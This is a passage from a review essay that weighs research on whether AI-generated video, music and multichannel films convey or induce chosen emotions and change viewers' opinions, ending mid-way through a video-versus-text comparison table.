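Naming the emotion worked almost as well as describing everything. The kind of cue mattered more than the number of cues, and describing the character's reaction helped most. When a prompt described only an event or a setting, the models often failed to infer the character's reaction. For example, one fear prompt describes a man in a narrow alley beside an open doorway with muddy footprints leading inside. A reader can guess that he is frightened, but a video model needs a prompt that describes his eyes widening and his body recoiling.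 A prompt for Marta's scene should likewise describe both the good news and her face when the phone rings.

When a scene included a character, describing how the place felt also worked better than giving instructions for filming it. Phrases such as "a clear, lively sense of play" succeeded 27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for matching instructions about light, colour, framing and camera movement. In empty scenes, the two approaches did about equally well, at 38 and 37 per cent. Perhaps a neutral face undermines a mood that the setting could convey by itself. If so, the charity's grey shots of water need less direction than its shots of the invented child.

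Each figure in the table is based on only 32 videos per model, so small differences, such as 62 against 64 per cent, mean little. The evidence that describing a reaction helps is much stronger. Adding such a description raised success by about 45 percentage points on average, and the improvement was statistically significant for nine of the 12 models when the description was added to a setting and for seven when it was added to an event.

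The prompts never mentioned sound, but eight of the models produced it. Among clips that showed the right emotion, the sound supported that emotion in 83 per cent of Seedance 2.5's clips but only 41 per cent of Kling 3.0's. So generating picture and sound together doesn't ensure that both convey the same emotion. Some of the clips without supporting sound may have had neutral sound rather than sound that clashed with the picture.

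### Recognising the emotion in generated music

*Almoclips* (Go, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested six music generators by asking for instrumental music that conveyed one of 12 emotions, such as "happy", "scared", "gloomy" or "calm". Each prompt contained little more than the emotion word. A group of 111 people rated 991 ten-second clips from 1 to 9 for how pleasant and how arousing the music sounded. The study compared these ratings with existing ratings of the emotion words.

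Every generator's music was rated more neutral than the word for the emotion it was meant to express. Happy music was rated less positive than the word "happy", and gloomy music less negative than "gloomy". Go and colleagues conclude that the generators have a limited ability to express strong or subtle emotions. But the study included no human-composed music, and ten seconds of angry piano music by a person might also seem milder than the word "angry". The listeners also completed the survey in Korean, while the target ratings were for English words. The study therefore can't show how much of the gap between music and words is due to the generators.

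The generators conveyed arousal better than valence. Listeners could usually tell energetic music from quiet music, but pleasant and unpleasant quiet music overlapped a good deal. The charity's slow piano, meant to make viewers feel pity, might therefore just sound peaceful. The two commercial generators, Suno and Udio, also made music that sounded more pleasant than requested, while the four open-source ones tended to make it sound less pleasant. Go and colleagues suggest that people hear well-produced audio as more pleasant. If so, better sound quality could make it harder to produce a convincingly sad score.

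In *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music*, Qi, Song and Yu (2026) played 283 students orchestral pieces made with Suno V3, a 2024 model, and works by human composers, then asked them to choose the emotion from a list of eight. Students recognised the intended emotion more often in the human music, by 25.4 percentage points for rage, 21.5 for ecstasy and 17.0 for terror. The 4.2-point gap for grief was not statistically significant.

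Suno was compared with strong human-composed music, including Chopin's "Revolutionary" étude and music from *Psycho*. But Qi and colleagues had generated 80 AI pieces and kept the 16 that best expressed the target emotions, which favored Suno. They also joined the four pieces for each emotion and source into one track, so each comparison depends on very little music. The results are still encouraging for sad scores, where Suno came closest to the composers.

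### What listeners feel

Recognising an emotion in music may make people more likely to feel it. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which 22 people listened to 75 AI-generated clips. The emotion listeners recognised was associated with the emotion they felt, though this doesn't show that one caused the other. Listeners also recognised "energetic" music more accurately than "peaceful" or "sluggish" music, which fits the finding that generators convey quiet moods less clearly.

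*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2025) compares music that Suno and a human producer made from the same two briefs. One brief asked for music to relieve anxiety, and the other for music to lift the listener's mood. In September 2024, 152 people listened to the four resulting one-minute pieces.

Listeners chose the human piece as more effective for the target emotion 58.9 per cent of the time and the AI piece 33.9 per cent of the time. The AI music did much worse when it was meant to be upbeat. Among people who didn't know which piece was AI-generated, 51 per cent chose the AI piece as more effective when the target was calm, but only 12 per cent did when it was upbeat. Yet people liked the AI music about as much as the human music overall, so how much they like a piece is a poor measure of whether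 it has the intended emotional effect.

Listeners also rated the emotions each piece made them feel. The source of the music didn't change which kinds of emotion they reported, though human music produced stronger feelings in some cases. The human advantage seems smaller for felt emotion than for judgments of effectiveness. But the study used only one piece per source and mood, so the results depend a lot on how good those four pieces were. Myndstream, the company that composed the human music, also employed one of the researchers.

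### What viewers feel when AI makes the soundtrack

Fišer and colleagues tested AI music with video. They took 14 clips of up to 23 seconds from the video site Vimeo and removed the sound. The clips included a boy playing dangerously with an axe, a girl covering facial bruises with make-up and an advertisement for ice cream. Ten people watched the silent clips, rated their valence and arousal, named the main emotion and suggested keywords for the content and a suitable soundtrack. The researchers then prepared three soundtracks for each clip:

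- **Human music:** the excerpt whose emotional ratings best matched the clip's, from a database of 110 pieces of film music.
- **AI music from keywords:** music from the generator Stable Audio, using a detailed prompt that ChatGPT wrote from the keywords.
- **AI music from ratings:** music from the same generator, using a prompt with only the valence, the arousal and the most common emotion.

The researchers adjusted the soundtracks to similar volumes and randomly assigned 88 people to three groups, of 29, 29 and 30. Each group watched all 14 clips with one kind of soundtrack while instruments took measurements from their eyes and skin. After every clip, participants answered questions about its emotion and music.

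| Average result | Human music | AI music from keywords | AI music from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | 4.20 mm | 4.37 mm | 4.31 mm |
| Arousal (1–9) | 4.93 | 5.40 | 5.56 |
| Valence (1–9) | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.48 |
| Fit between music and video (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.76 | 3.43 |
| Familiarity of the music (1–5) | 3.31 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Electrical resistance of the skin | 345,000 ohms | 439,000 ohms | 287,000 ohms |

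Participants had wider pupils and gave higher arousal ratings with both kinds of AI music than with the human music. Valence didn't differ significantly, and participants agreed about each clip's main emotion to a similar extent in all three groups. They thought the AI music made from keywords fitted the videos best, which suggests that describing a scene to a music generator helps more than giving it emotional coordinates.

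Pupils widen when people are excited, but also when they pay attention, meet something new or make a mental effort, so the wider pupils of people who heard AI music don't show that it excited them more. The brightness of the videos can't explain the difference, because everyone watched the same clips. Mental effort could explain it, since the AI music was less familiar and Fišer and colleagues suggest that people had to work harder to process it. The skin measurements don't settle whether the AI music was more exciting. Skin resistance falls as arousal rises, and it was highest in the group that heard keyword-based AI music, yet that group reported more arousal than the group that heard human music. Blink counts don't settle it either, because neither AI group differed significantly from the human-music group.

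The published standard deviations for pupil diameter are also implausible for human eyes. They are between 6 and 7 millimetres, larger than the average pupil in the study, which suggests an error in the data or the reporting. The test results also look too strong for 88 people, so Fišer and colleagues probably counted each person's 14 viewings as independent observations. Because some people have wider pupils or drier skin than others, this would make a chance difference between groups look more certain than it is. The same problem may affect the arousal ratings.

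The lack of a difference in valence is also hard to interpret. If a soundtrack made the sad clips sadder and the happy clips happier, the average over all 14 would hardly change. The pictures may also have determined how pleasant each clip seemed, regardless of the music. A fourth group watching in silence would have helped show how much the music contributed. The ten people who saw the silent clips can't serve as that group, because the researchers used their answers to choose the music.

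The AI music came from the version of Stable Audio available in March and April 2024. Fišer and colleagues considered a newer version significantly better by the time they wrote the paper. A better generator might make music that sounds more familiar, which could remove the difference in pupil size. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about current tools, but it does show that even in 2024, AI music could accompany a short video without making it noticeably less pleasant or changing the emotion people perceived in it.

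### What viewers feel when AI makes the pictures

*Minds Versus Codes* (Shitova, Kabalska and colleagues, 2026, *Psychology & Marketing*) compared two advertisements for an invented careers service. In both, four young people give in to social pressure, then learn to be themselves. Hailuo, an AI video generator, made the footage for one version, and student actors recreated its scenes for the other. Both used the same script and music, "Arrival of the Birds" by The Cinematic Orchestra.

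Twenty students took part, ten for each version. They filled in the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule before and after watching. A headset recorded electrical activity in their brains, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They didn't learn that AI had made one of the advertisements until an interview afterwards.

Both versions tended to raise positive feelings and lower negative ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in positive (p = 0.909) or negative feelings (p = 0.160). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions had the same effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The headset's engagement scores also overlapped almost completely, ranging from 42 to 95 for the actors and from 45 to 95 for the AI version.

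The paper's abstract nevertheless states that AI content "matches and even outperforms" human advertisements in evoking emotion. The data support neither claim. With ten people in each group, a study is likely to detect a difference only if it is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations or more. With a difference that large, the average viewer of one version would feel better than about 90 per cent of the people who watched the other. The study could easily miss a smaller difference that still mattered commercially.

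A study of 20 people can still show that the equipment and procedure work, reveal reactions worth testing on more people, and detect a complete failure, such as footage so strange that almost nobody responds to the story. Shitova and colleagues found no such failure, and several viewers of the AI version described feeling inspired. But the experiment can't show how much of this was due to the generated pictures, because the viewers also heard stirring music by human musicians. It also doesn't compare AI with the best human work, because the actors were copying scenes that Hailuo had already made.

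AI did less well in a comparison with professional advertising. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) reports that human-made advertisements scored 11 points above the benchmark on average, while AI-made ones scored five points below it. The scores, from the market-research company Ipsos, predict short-term sales and don't directly measure what viewers feel. However, the AI advertisements did best when the brief was simple and focused on a product, and did poorly when it called for storytelling or emotion, as the brief for the charity's film did.

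### Can AI produce a chosen feeling on demand?

These results support the claim that AI can generate content that expresses a chosen emotion on demand, with some qualifications. A producer who prompts a leading video model for a sad woman will usually get one, and can try again if not. The producer has less control over how sad the woman looks, and slow music generated for the scene may sound more peaceful than sad. Having a person choose among several outputs can make up for some of this.

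There is much less evidence that AI can make an audience feel a chosen emotion. The soundtrack and advertising experiments compared AI content with human content, which shows whether AI is a reasonable substitute but not whether a sender can choose what viewers feel. To test that, researchers would need to choose a feeling in advance, make one film to produce it and another to produce a different feeling, and ask enough viewers what they felt after each. The study of calm and upbeat music came closest, but it used four pieces of music and no pictures.

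Newer models make more convincing footage and music than the models used in the studies of felt emotion, so the 2024 results probably understate what AI can do now. But a better picture of a crying child mainly makes the child's sadness easier to see. The charity's producer would still have to show the film to people to find out what they feel.

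## Do words, music and pictures together move people more than each alone?

People usually report stronger feelings when they see an emotional picture with matching music than when they see the picture alone. It is much less clear whether the match adds anything beyond the separate effects of the music and the picture. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists who used photographs, films and music made by people, and combined two channels at a time rather than three.

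### Adding, interacting and averaging

Suppose viewers of the charity's film rate their pity from 0 to 10. Neutral pictures with neutral music get an average of 2. Sad pictures with neutral music get 5, and neutral pictures with sad music get 3. If the effects simply add up, sad pictures with sad music will get 6, which is the starting 2 plus 3 for the pictures and 1 for the music. The charity should then use both, but matching sad music to sad pictures adds nothing extra, because the music adds the same one point to neutral pictures.

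If the version with sad pictures and sad music gets 8 instead, there is an interaction:

interaction = (both sad − only pictures sad) − (only music sad − neither sad)

= (8 − 5) − (3 − 2) = 2

The sad music now adds three points to sad pictures but only one to neutral pictures. The extra two points come from the combination.

Viewers might also average the channels. Suppose they rate the sadness of the pictures 8 in silence and the sadness of the music 4 with a blank screen. If they give both equal weight, they rate the combination 6, so adding the music makes the film less sad. Researchers who only compared sad music with neutral music would miss this. Neutral music rated 2 by itself would lower the average to 5, so the sad music would seem to make the film sadder.

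Rating scales can also hide an interaction through a ceiling effect. If the silent pictures already score 9 out of 10, even perfectly matched music can add only one point.

### Why a match might help

Sound can help people interpret what they see, and the reverse. *Emotional pictures and sounds* (Gerdes, Wieser and Alpers, 2014) gives the example of a dog, which is easier to judge as dangerous or safe if you can both see its teeth and hear it growl. The paper reviews experiments in which people recognised emotions better from a face and a voice together than from either alone. The voice influenced judgments of the face even when researchers told people to attend to only one of them. But these experiments tested how well people recognised emotions, not what they felt themselves.

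People may be born with some sense of which sounds and pictures belong together. Fišer and colleagues cite evidence that four-month-old infants pay more attention to matching sounds and pictures, but also an argument that people learn what matches from Hollywood films. Adults share many of these associations. Cenerini, Vollero and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the role of emotions in audiovisual associations*, had people listen to ten songs while adjusting the colours and shapes on a screen with sliders. Sadness in the music influenced how bright they made the picture and how widely they scattered the shapes. People in earlier work the paper describes matched slow music in minor keys with darker, bluer colours. The charity's slow piano and grey water follow the same convention.

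Music can also change the meaning of an ambiguous picture. In a classic study, Marshall and Cohen (1988) used a silent animation of two triangles and a circle. Separate groups rated the film alone, two specially composed pieces called Strong and Weak, and the film with each piece. The music changed how people judged the shapes' personalities. According to Lipscomb's *Modeling Multimedia Cognition*, the ratings covered evaluation, potency and activity, which roughly correspond to valence, dominance and arousal. For potency and activity, ratings of the combination fit a simple average of the ratings for the film and the music. For evaluation, they also depended on how compatible the two were. The study therefore found mostly averaging, and it measured people's impressions of the shapes, not their own feelings.

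Marshall and Cohen proposed a "congruence-associationist" model to explain the results. In this model, music draws attention to whatever moves in time with it on screen, and viewers then connect that thing with what the music brings to mind. In Marta's scene, a chord that plays as her phone lights up could lead viewers to associate relief with the call rather than with her brother's coat.

Eye tracking gives some support to the attention part of the model. *Soundtrack design* reports that, in an experiment with 60 people, viewers looked at objects in a film sooner when it had music. They also felt more positive about the story, though their attitudes to the events in it didn't change.

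It is unclear how precisely music and pictures must be timed to each other. *The audio-visual integration effect on music emotion* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which people combined sights and sounds that arrived at different times, typically within a window of 150 to 450 milliseconds. EMSYNC's one-second tolerance is looser. But that research examined how people combine signals, often faces and voices, and a change of musical mood may not need such precise timing.

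A longer film could also move people through transportation, the psychologists' term for becoming so absorbed in a story that they stop noticing the room. Well-matched music could help keep viewers absorbed, while a familiar pop song might remind them they are watching an advertisement. Experiments with photographs or clips of a few seconds can hardly test this, because there is almost no story to get absorbed in.

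### Experiments that separate music from pictures

The simplest approach is to change only the music. Lipscomb describes an experiment by Thayer and Levenson, who played an industrial safety film about three accidents with two scores. One was a documentary-style score with gentle major seventh chords, and the other was a horror-style score with harsh, repetitive diminished chords. Viewers' skin conductance differed between the two. The pictures were identical, so the music must have caused the difference, but the experiment can't show whether the horror music affected viewers more with the accidents on screen than it would have alone.

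Ellis and Simons (2005), in *The Impact of Music on Subjective and Physiological Indices of Emotion*, tested this more directly by varying both film and music. They paired six-second film clips, which were pleasant or unpleasant and calm or exciting, with excerpts of classical music whose emotional character they had tested beforehand. The effects of film and music on the emotions viewers reported were roughly additive. Viewers' bodily responses followed a more complicated pattern, which Ellis and Simons describe as not always predictable.

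This is evidence against a large added effect from coordination, at least on the feelings people report. But six seconds is barely enough time for music to establish a mood, and too short for a clip to build towards a change like Marta's phone call.

*The emotional power of music* (Baumgartner, Lutz and colleagues, 2006) is often cited for the claim that music and pictures strengthen each other. The researchers showed nine women in a brain scanner happy, sad and frightening photographs, with and without classical music that conveyed the same emotion, and asked them to put themselves into the mood of what they saw and heard. The women's average rating of how involved they felt was 3.88 without music and 4.32 with it. The published test result implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.74 points for this increase. Music probably did make the women feel more involved, but the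 size of the effect is uncertain.

The women also tended to rate happy photographs as more pleasant, and sad and frightening ones as less pleasant, when they heard matching music. This result was not statistically significant (p = 0.083), possibly because music had little room to shift some of the ratings further. On a five-point scale, the happy material averaged 4.7 and the frightening material 1.3.

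The brain scans showed a larger difference, though they were analysed only for sad and frightening material. The amygdala, which helps to detect what is emotionally important, responded to pictures with music but not to pictures alone. Pictures alone produced more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex associated with deliberate thought. Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that people tend to evaluate an emotional picture, but that their emotional response is more automatic when music accompanies it.

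The experiment can't fully support that conclusion because it had no music-only condition. The music could have produced the extra activity without the pictures, as Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge. Calculating an interaction requires results from four conditions, and the experiment provides only two.

*Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds* summarises another experiment by Baumgartner's group, which included music alone. People felt more involved in the music than in the pictures, but their emotions matched the intended ones better with the pictures. This suggests a practical reason to use both, even if their combined effect is no greater than the sum of the two. The charity's footage could make clear that the feeling is pity for a flooded family, while the piano makes it stronger.

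In *Feeling the real world*, Eldar, Ganor and colleagues (2007) seem to have found evidence of a true interaction. They combined emotional music with neutral film, which supplied real-world detail but little emotion. The combination increased activity in the amygdala, the hippocampus and part of the prefrontal cortex, but the music alone did not. They argue that emotions need something concrete to be about, and that the film provided it.

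However, music can affect the amygdala without pictures. Koelsch, Skouras and colleagues (2013), in *The roles of superficial amygdala and auditory cortex*, played joyful, frightening and neutral music to 18 people. Compared with neutral music, joyful music increased the signal in one part of the amygdala and frightening music decreased it. The response came at the start of each 30-second excerpt and then faded. Averaging over a larger region or a longer time could hide such a brief, local response, which may be why Eldar and colleagues found none. Finding an effect in one condition and not in another doesn't prove that the two conditions differ. Amygdala activity also can't be used to tell which emotion a person feels, or how strongly.

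Koelsch and colleagues did find a possible way for music to strengthen the effect of pictures. During frightening music, activity in the amygdala became more closely linked with activity in visual areas, which they interpret as a sign of visual alertness. Someone who hears a threat may start looking for it. If so, tense music might make viewers search the grey water in the charity's video for a body, even if the producer didn't intend that.

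Meta-analyses that rank methods of inducing moods, such as films, music and stories, can't show whether words, music and pictures move people more together than alone. Most films combine several of these, but the studies of films and music also differ in length, content and instructions to participants. A larger average effect for films would therefore not show that combining them caused it.

### When combining channels doesn't help

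Adding a matching picture to music can weaken the emotion the music produces. Pan and colleagues played two minutes of happy or sad classical music to 32 students, who saw a happy face, a sad face or a plain grey screen. The students then rated how happy and how sad the music had made them feel. According to the paper's abstract, matching faces made the emotion more intense for both kinds of music. But in the detailed results for sad music, students reported less sadness with either face than with the grey screen. Happy music made them happier with either face, so the match can't explain the increase.

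Some of these results may be reporting errors, since according to the same passage, happy faces made happy music sadder. A further experiment gave a clearer result. Its 32 students reported stronger emotions when the face matched the music than when it didn't. But nobody heard the music without a face, so we can't tell whether matching faces strengthened the emotions or mismatched ones weakened them. Heart rates don't resolve the question either. With sad music, they were lower for matching faces than for mismatched ones in the first experiment. In the second, they were higher for matching faces when the face appeared for 40 seconds, and didn't differ significantly when it stayed longer.

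Research on musical performance is also divided. Pan and colleagues describe studies in which people's skin responded at least as strongly to sound alone as to sound and picture together, and another in which it responded more strongly to the combination. They also cite a meta-analysis by Platz, which found that people appreciate music more when they see it performed. But appreciating a sad piece more may not make them feel sadder.

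Music may even affect people more when they have nothing to look at. Koelsch and colleagues cite a study in which frightening music produced more activity in and around the amygdala when people listened with their eyes closed than with their eyes open. Neutral music produced no such difference. Perhaps listeners imagined something worse than what was in front of them. A charity's radio appeal could likewise benefit from letting listeners picture the child themselves, although people don't always imagine what a producer wants.

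A deliberate mismatch can also be effective. The musicologist Nicholas Cook distinguishes music that conveys the same meaning as the pictures from music that complements or contradicts them. He argues that the combination creates a meaning that neither had alone and that mixing or averaging can't explain. For example, a cheerful holiday jingle over footage of a drowned resort might seem bitter, though neither is bitter alone. A system that scores videos by how closely their words, music and pictures match would give this video a low score. Cook bases his case on close readings of works such as Madonna's "Material Girl" video and Disney's *Fantasia*, and psychologists, including Lipscomb, who reviewed his book, have urged researchers to test his ideas experimentally.

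Music that contrasts with the pictures may help people remember what they saw. In *The role of music induced emotions on recognition memory of filmed events*, Damjanovic and Kawalec showed people a comedy trailer with happy music, sad music or no music. Those who heard sad music recognised what they had seen better than either other group. They may have paid closer attention because the music puzzled them. The charity might want this effect if it cares more about viewers remembering the flood later than about them feeling pity now.

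Extra channels can also interfere with each other. Gerdes and colleagues report that people identified an emotion more slowly and less accurately when the same emotional information was repeated within one sense, whereas matching information from a face and a voice helped. Viewers have to look at both captions and footage, so captions that repeat what the footage shows could distract from it. Narration avoids this but competes with the music, since viewers have to listen to both.

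Viewers may also notice that the piano, the rain and the narrator's trembling voice are all meant to make them feel pity, and resist. None of these experiments tested whether this happens. Volunteers in a laboratory have little reason to resist, especially when researchers have asked them to get into the mood, as Baumgartner and colleagues did. Someone who suspects that a charity wants money may react differently.

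### How to test coordination in AI-generated films

To measure what coordination contributes, researchers would have to keep the content the same and change only how the parts fit together. Fišer and colleagues compared AI music with human music, so their study doesn't measure the effect of coordination.

With generative tools, a researcher could take one film about the flood and make a sad and a hopeful version of each channel. The footage would keep the same shots but change the light and colour, as EmoWorld's atmosphere control does. The score would keep its melody, tempo and instruments but change from minor to major. The narrator would read the same words in a different tone. Combining these versions in every way gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 films. Each version appears in four of them, so an especially good score would help matched and mismatched films equally.

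To show that coordination works, the researchers would need to check whether the entirely sad film produces more pity than the sum of the separate effects of its footage, score and voice. Viewers would probably feel more pity after this film than after the other seven, but that would also happen if the effects only added up. The researchers would also need versions without music or without pictures, to tell whether the effects add or average.

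Synchronisation needs a separate test. The researchers could play the same score four seconds late, so that the words, music and pictures each still convey the intended emotion but the key change no longer coincides with the cut. If viewers respond equally strongly to both versions, the synchronisation that tools such as EMSYNC provide matters more for polish than for emotional effect.

All versions should last equally long. In *Emotion Elicitation*, Uhrig, Trautmann and colleagues (2016) showed 144 people six seconds of a single picture, three pictures in a row or film. They ran the comparison because the common belief that films move people more than pictures had never been tested directly. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with several stories and scores, since the result from one flood film could depend on a melody that happened to work well. Viewers should report what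 they felt separately from what they thought the film expressed, and should not know which version they received.

Such an experiment needs many participants. Suppose each person sees one of four films that combine sad or hopeful footage with a sad or hopeful score, and individual ratings of pity have a standard deviation of 2 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point effect of the score, researchers need about 125 people in total. They need about 500 to detect a one-point interaction, which means that the score's effect differs by one point between the sad and hopeful footage. The estimate of this difference is twice as uncertain as the estimate of the score's overall effect, and halving the uncertainty takes four times as many people. Detecting a half-point interaction would take about 2,000 people. Small experiments that find no interaction are therefore weak evidence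 that there is none.

Researchers would also have to generate the channels separately. If they asked a joint audio-video model for the same scene with sadder music, the model might also change the child's face, and then they couldn't tell which change had moved the viewers.

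## Does emotional video change what people believe or do?

Video can change people's opinions, but in the largest direct comparison it was only slightly more persuasive than a written version of the same message. Emotional music and pictures changed how people intended to vote in one pair of experiments. Few researchers have followed viewers long enough to see whether they act differently, and most recent work on persuasion by AI tests text conversations rather than films.

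### Two routes to persuasion

Psychologists often explain persuasion with the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. People on the central route weigh the arguments and evidence, while people on the peripheral route think less and rely on cues such as their mood or how easy the message is to follow. For example, a viewer of a charity video is on the central route if he asks whether £20 can really buy a flooded family a water filter, and on the peripheral route if he gives because the piano music and the child's face made him sad.

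People are more likely to weigh the arguments when they care about the subject and have the time and knowledge to think about it. The model predicts that opinions formed this way last longer and affect behaviour more. If so, the effects of a film that works only by creating a mood should fade quickly.

Video offers many peripheral cues, which are features other than the argument itself that can persuade people. Clear captions and a natural voice make a message easier to process, and people tend to find such messages more convincing, which psychologists call the fluency heuristic. Music and lighting can work through the affect heuristic, in which people judge something by how they feel about it.

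### An AI system built around both routes

*CogenPVG* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes short persuasive videos on general topics. The user enters a topic and a side, such as "buy a used car" and "supporting". The system then works in four stages. In each stage, an AI generator agent produces material, an AI critic agent scores it from 1 to 10 and suggests changes, and the generator tries again.

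1. In argument reasoning, the generator proposes about three viewpoints, runs three web searches for each and picks out facts such as exact figures. The critic checks the evidence and the logic.
2. In storyboard planning, the generator groups the arguments into chapters. It gives each chapter an emotion, such as calm or sad, and describes music to match. It then divides the chapters into shots, with a scene, a camera movement and spoken lines for each. The critic checks that the emotion suits the chapter, that the music can convey it and that the lines sound conversational.
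3. In asset creation, an image model draws the first frame of each shot, and the critic can have it edited before a video model animates it. Other models speak the lines in a suitable tone and compose about 30 seconds of music for each chapter.
4. In post-editing, the generator highlights important words in the captions and adds a few words of on-screen text in colours that suit the chapter's mood. The system then joins everything, with a fade between chapters.

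The first stage targets the central route to persuasion, and the other three target the peripheral route. The generators use GPT-5.4 and the critics use GPT-4o, with a separate model to judge the audio. Each video costs about $2.21 and takes 34 minutes to make.

Planning by chapter lets the mood change partway through a video, which solves a problem that MoodSmith users had. The charity could have one chapter for pity and another for hope, each with its own music. But the system matches music to chapters, not to individual cuts, so it would do little for the timing of Marta's phone call.

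### How far viewers' opinions moved

Xiao and colleagues made videos for and against each of 36 messages on 18 themes, which gave 72 persuasion goals. Their 36 participants, all native Chinese speakers, compared pairs of videos and rated how much they agreed with the videos' positions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average attitude shift for each system.

| System | Attitude shift (points) | CogenPVG more persuasive | CogenPVG less persuasive |
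|---|---|---|---|
| CogenPVG | 0.604 | – | – |
| AutoPVG: one agent does all four stages | 0.444 | 49% | 22% |
| DirectPVG: no argument stage and no critics | 0.347 | 54% | 20% |
| VideoGen: stock footage | 0.257 | 69% | 19% |
| MM-StoryAgent: narrated stories | 0.243 | 64% | 22% |
| Anim-Director: animated stories | 0.127 | 79% | 9% |

CogenPVG did best on both measures, but its advantage over the storytelling systems probably has more to do with arguments than emotion. Anim-Director, for example, left out the comparison between new and used cars and ended by recommending that people buy a car they like. AutoPVG and DirectPVG are fairer comparisons, and CogenPVG led them by 0.16 and 0.26 points. The paper gives no margin of error for these gaps.

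The experiment can't show how much the video format contributed, because nobody read the script by itself. A page of text with the same facts might have shifted opinions by more or less than the video's 0.604 points. There was also no group that saw an unrelated video. Some of the shift could come from people guessing what the researchers wanted, though that would affect the other systems' scores too. People also change their minds more easily about used cars than about abortion.

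Xiao and colleagues also asked an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to play viewers with each starting opinion from 1 to 5. CogenPVG's videos shifted the simulated viewers' opinions by 1.63 points on average, more than two and a half times as much as real viewers' opinions. A simulated viewer who started out strongly disagreeing moved by 3.27 points, almost to full agreement. Testing a campaign on simulated viewers like these would greatly overestimate its effect.

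### Why the test doesn't isolate emotion

To learn what the critics contributed, Xiao and colleagues removed some of them and made new videos for 36 of the goals. Engineers call this kind of test an ablation. People rated how persuasive the videos were from 1 to 5:

| | Without peripheral critics | With peripheral critics |
|---|---|---|
| Without central critic | 3.569 | 3.417 |
| With central critic | 3.167 | 3.764 |

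The peripheral critics raised persuasiveness by 0.60 points when the central critic was also used, but lowered it by 0.15 points when it wasn't. The interaction, calculated as for sad pictures and sad music, is therefore about 0.75 points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the central and peripheral routes need to be balanced, and that strengthening only one can interfere with the other.

That may be right, but the version with all the critics scored only 0.195 points higher than the version with none. The published averages are consistent with 72 ratings per version. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The pairwise comparisons are slightly more encouraging, with the full system's video rated higher than the version without critics in 46 per cent of cases and lower in 25 per cent. Chance variation in generating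 the videos also affects the results, as the repeated runs in EmoTrace-Bench showed.

Even a reliable difference wouldn't show the effect of music, because all four versions had music and the generator assigned an emotion to each chapter in all of them. The peripheral critics also reviewed the images, voice, wording, captions and on-screen text colour, and the researchers removed all of these checks together. The ablation therefore measures the value of reviewing a video's presentation. To measure emotional coordination, the researchers would have needed versions with no music or with mismatched music.

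A more moving video may not always be more persuasive. With only the peripheral critics, people rated the videos' emotional power at 3.26, up from 3.02 with no critics, but rated the videos slightly less persuasive. Although these differences are small, they are a reason to measure emotional power and persuasiveness separately.

### The same script with emotional music and pictures

Two older experiments come closer to isolating the effect of emotion because they kept the words the same. In *Striking a Responsive Chord*, Brader (2005) recruited 286 adults in Massachusetts in the summer of 1998 for what he described as a study of television news. During a break in the news, they saw an ad for one of two real candidates in the upcoming Democratic primary for governor.

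In the enthusiasm experiment, every viewer heard an upbeat script. Some heard it with plain pictures of towns and government buildings and no music, and others with uplifting music and warm, colourful pictures of children. In the fear experiment, viewers heard a gloomy script with either the plain pictures or tense, discordant music and grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use. The table shows the percentage-point change after adding the emotional music and pictures.

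| Outcome | Enthusiasm | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely intended to vote | +29 | +8 (not significant) |
| Kept the same preference | +16 | −8 (not significant) |
| Switched to the advertised candidate | −10 (not significant) | +26 |
| Remembered a related news story | −13 (not significant) | +21 |

Enthusiasm made viewers more eager to vote and strengthened the preference they already had, even when they preferred the opponent. Fear persuaded viewers and changed how they decided. Compared with viewers of the plain version, they relied less on their earlier preference and more on their views of the candidates' policies and character.

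This is hard to reconcile with a design like CogenPVG's, which treats emotion as a peripheral cue. Frightening music seems to have made people think more about the issues, and Brader argues that emotional appeals can encourage the reasoned choices that are desirable in a democracy. But viewers must have given most of their opinions of the candidates after seeing the advertisement, so some may have chosen a candidate first and then adjusted their opinions to fit.

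The effects are also less certain than they look. The test result for intention to vote implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to about 58 points. The interval for switching to the advertised candidate is narrower, from roughly 10 to 42 points. At the end, Brader asked people how the advertisements had made them feel. Viewers of the frightening version recalled more anxiety, but the difference just misses significance (p ≈ 0.06) on the two-sided test he used for his main results.

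Brader changed the music and the pictures together, so either could have produced the effects. The pictures may also have worked as evidence, since footage of drug use supports a claim that drugs are a problem. He never paired a gloomy script with cheerful music, which he thought would seem unrealistic, so the experiments don't test whether matching the words, music and pictures adds to the effects.

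Brader called for replications and warned that bursts of motivation are likely to fade. He also checked his results against a national survey from 2000. People who felt enthusiastic about the presidential candidates were more likely to report having voted, but anxiety had no significant link with voting. This fits his experiments but can't show that the feelings caused people to vote. Later research on political advertising makes effects as large as his look unlikely in ordinary campaigns. For example, a 2020 analysis of 59 randomised experiments found that political advertisements had small effects whatever the message, sender or audience.

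### Video compared with a transcript

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared video with text in a study of 7,609 Americans, using 48 professional political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each message, a participant watched the clip, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or saw nothing.

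Wittenberg and colleagues distinguished between whether viewers believe an event took place, such as Bernie Sanders really calling for free public college, and whether they agree that college should be free. David Rand, one of the researchers, compared this in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* to an advertisement for stain remover, where you can believe that the stain disappeared without wanting to buy the product.

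| Effect, in standard deviations | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened: video over text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message: video over text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share: video over text | 0.08 | 0.08 |
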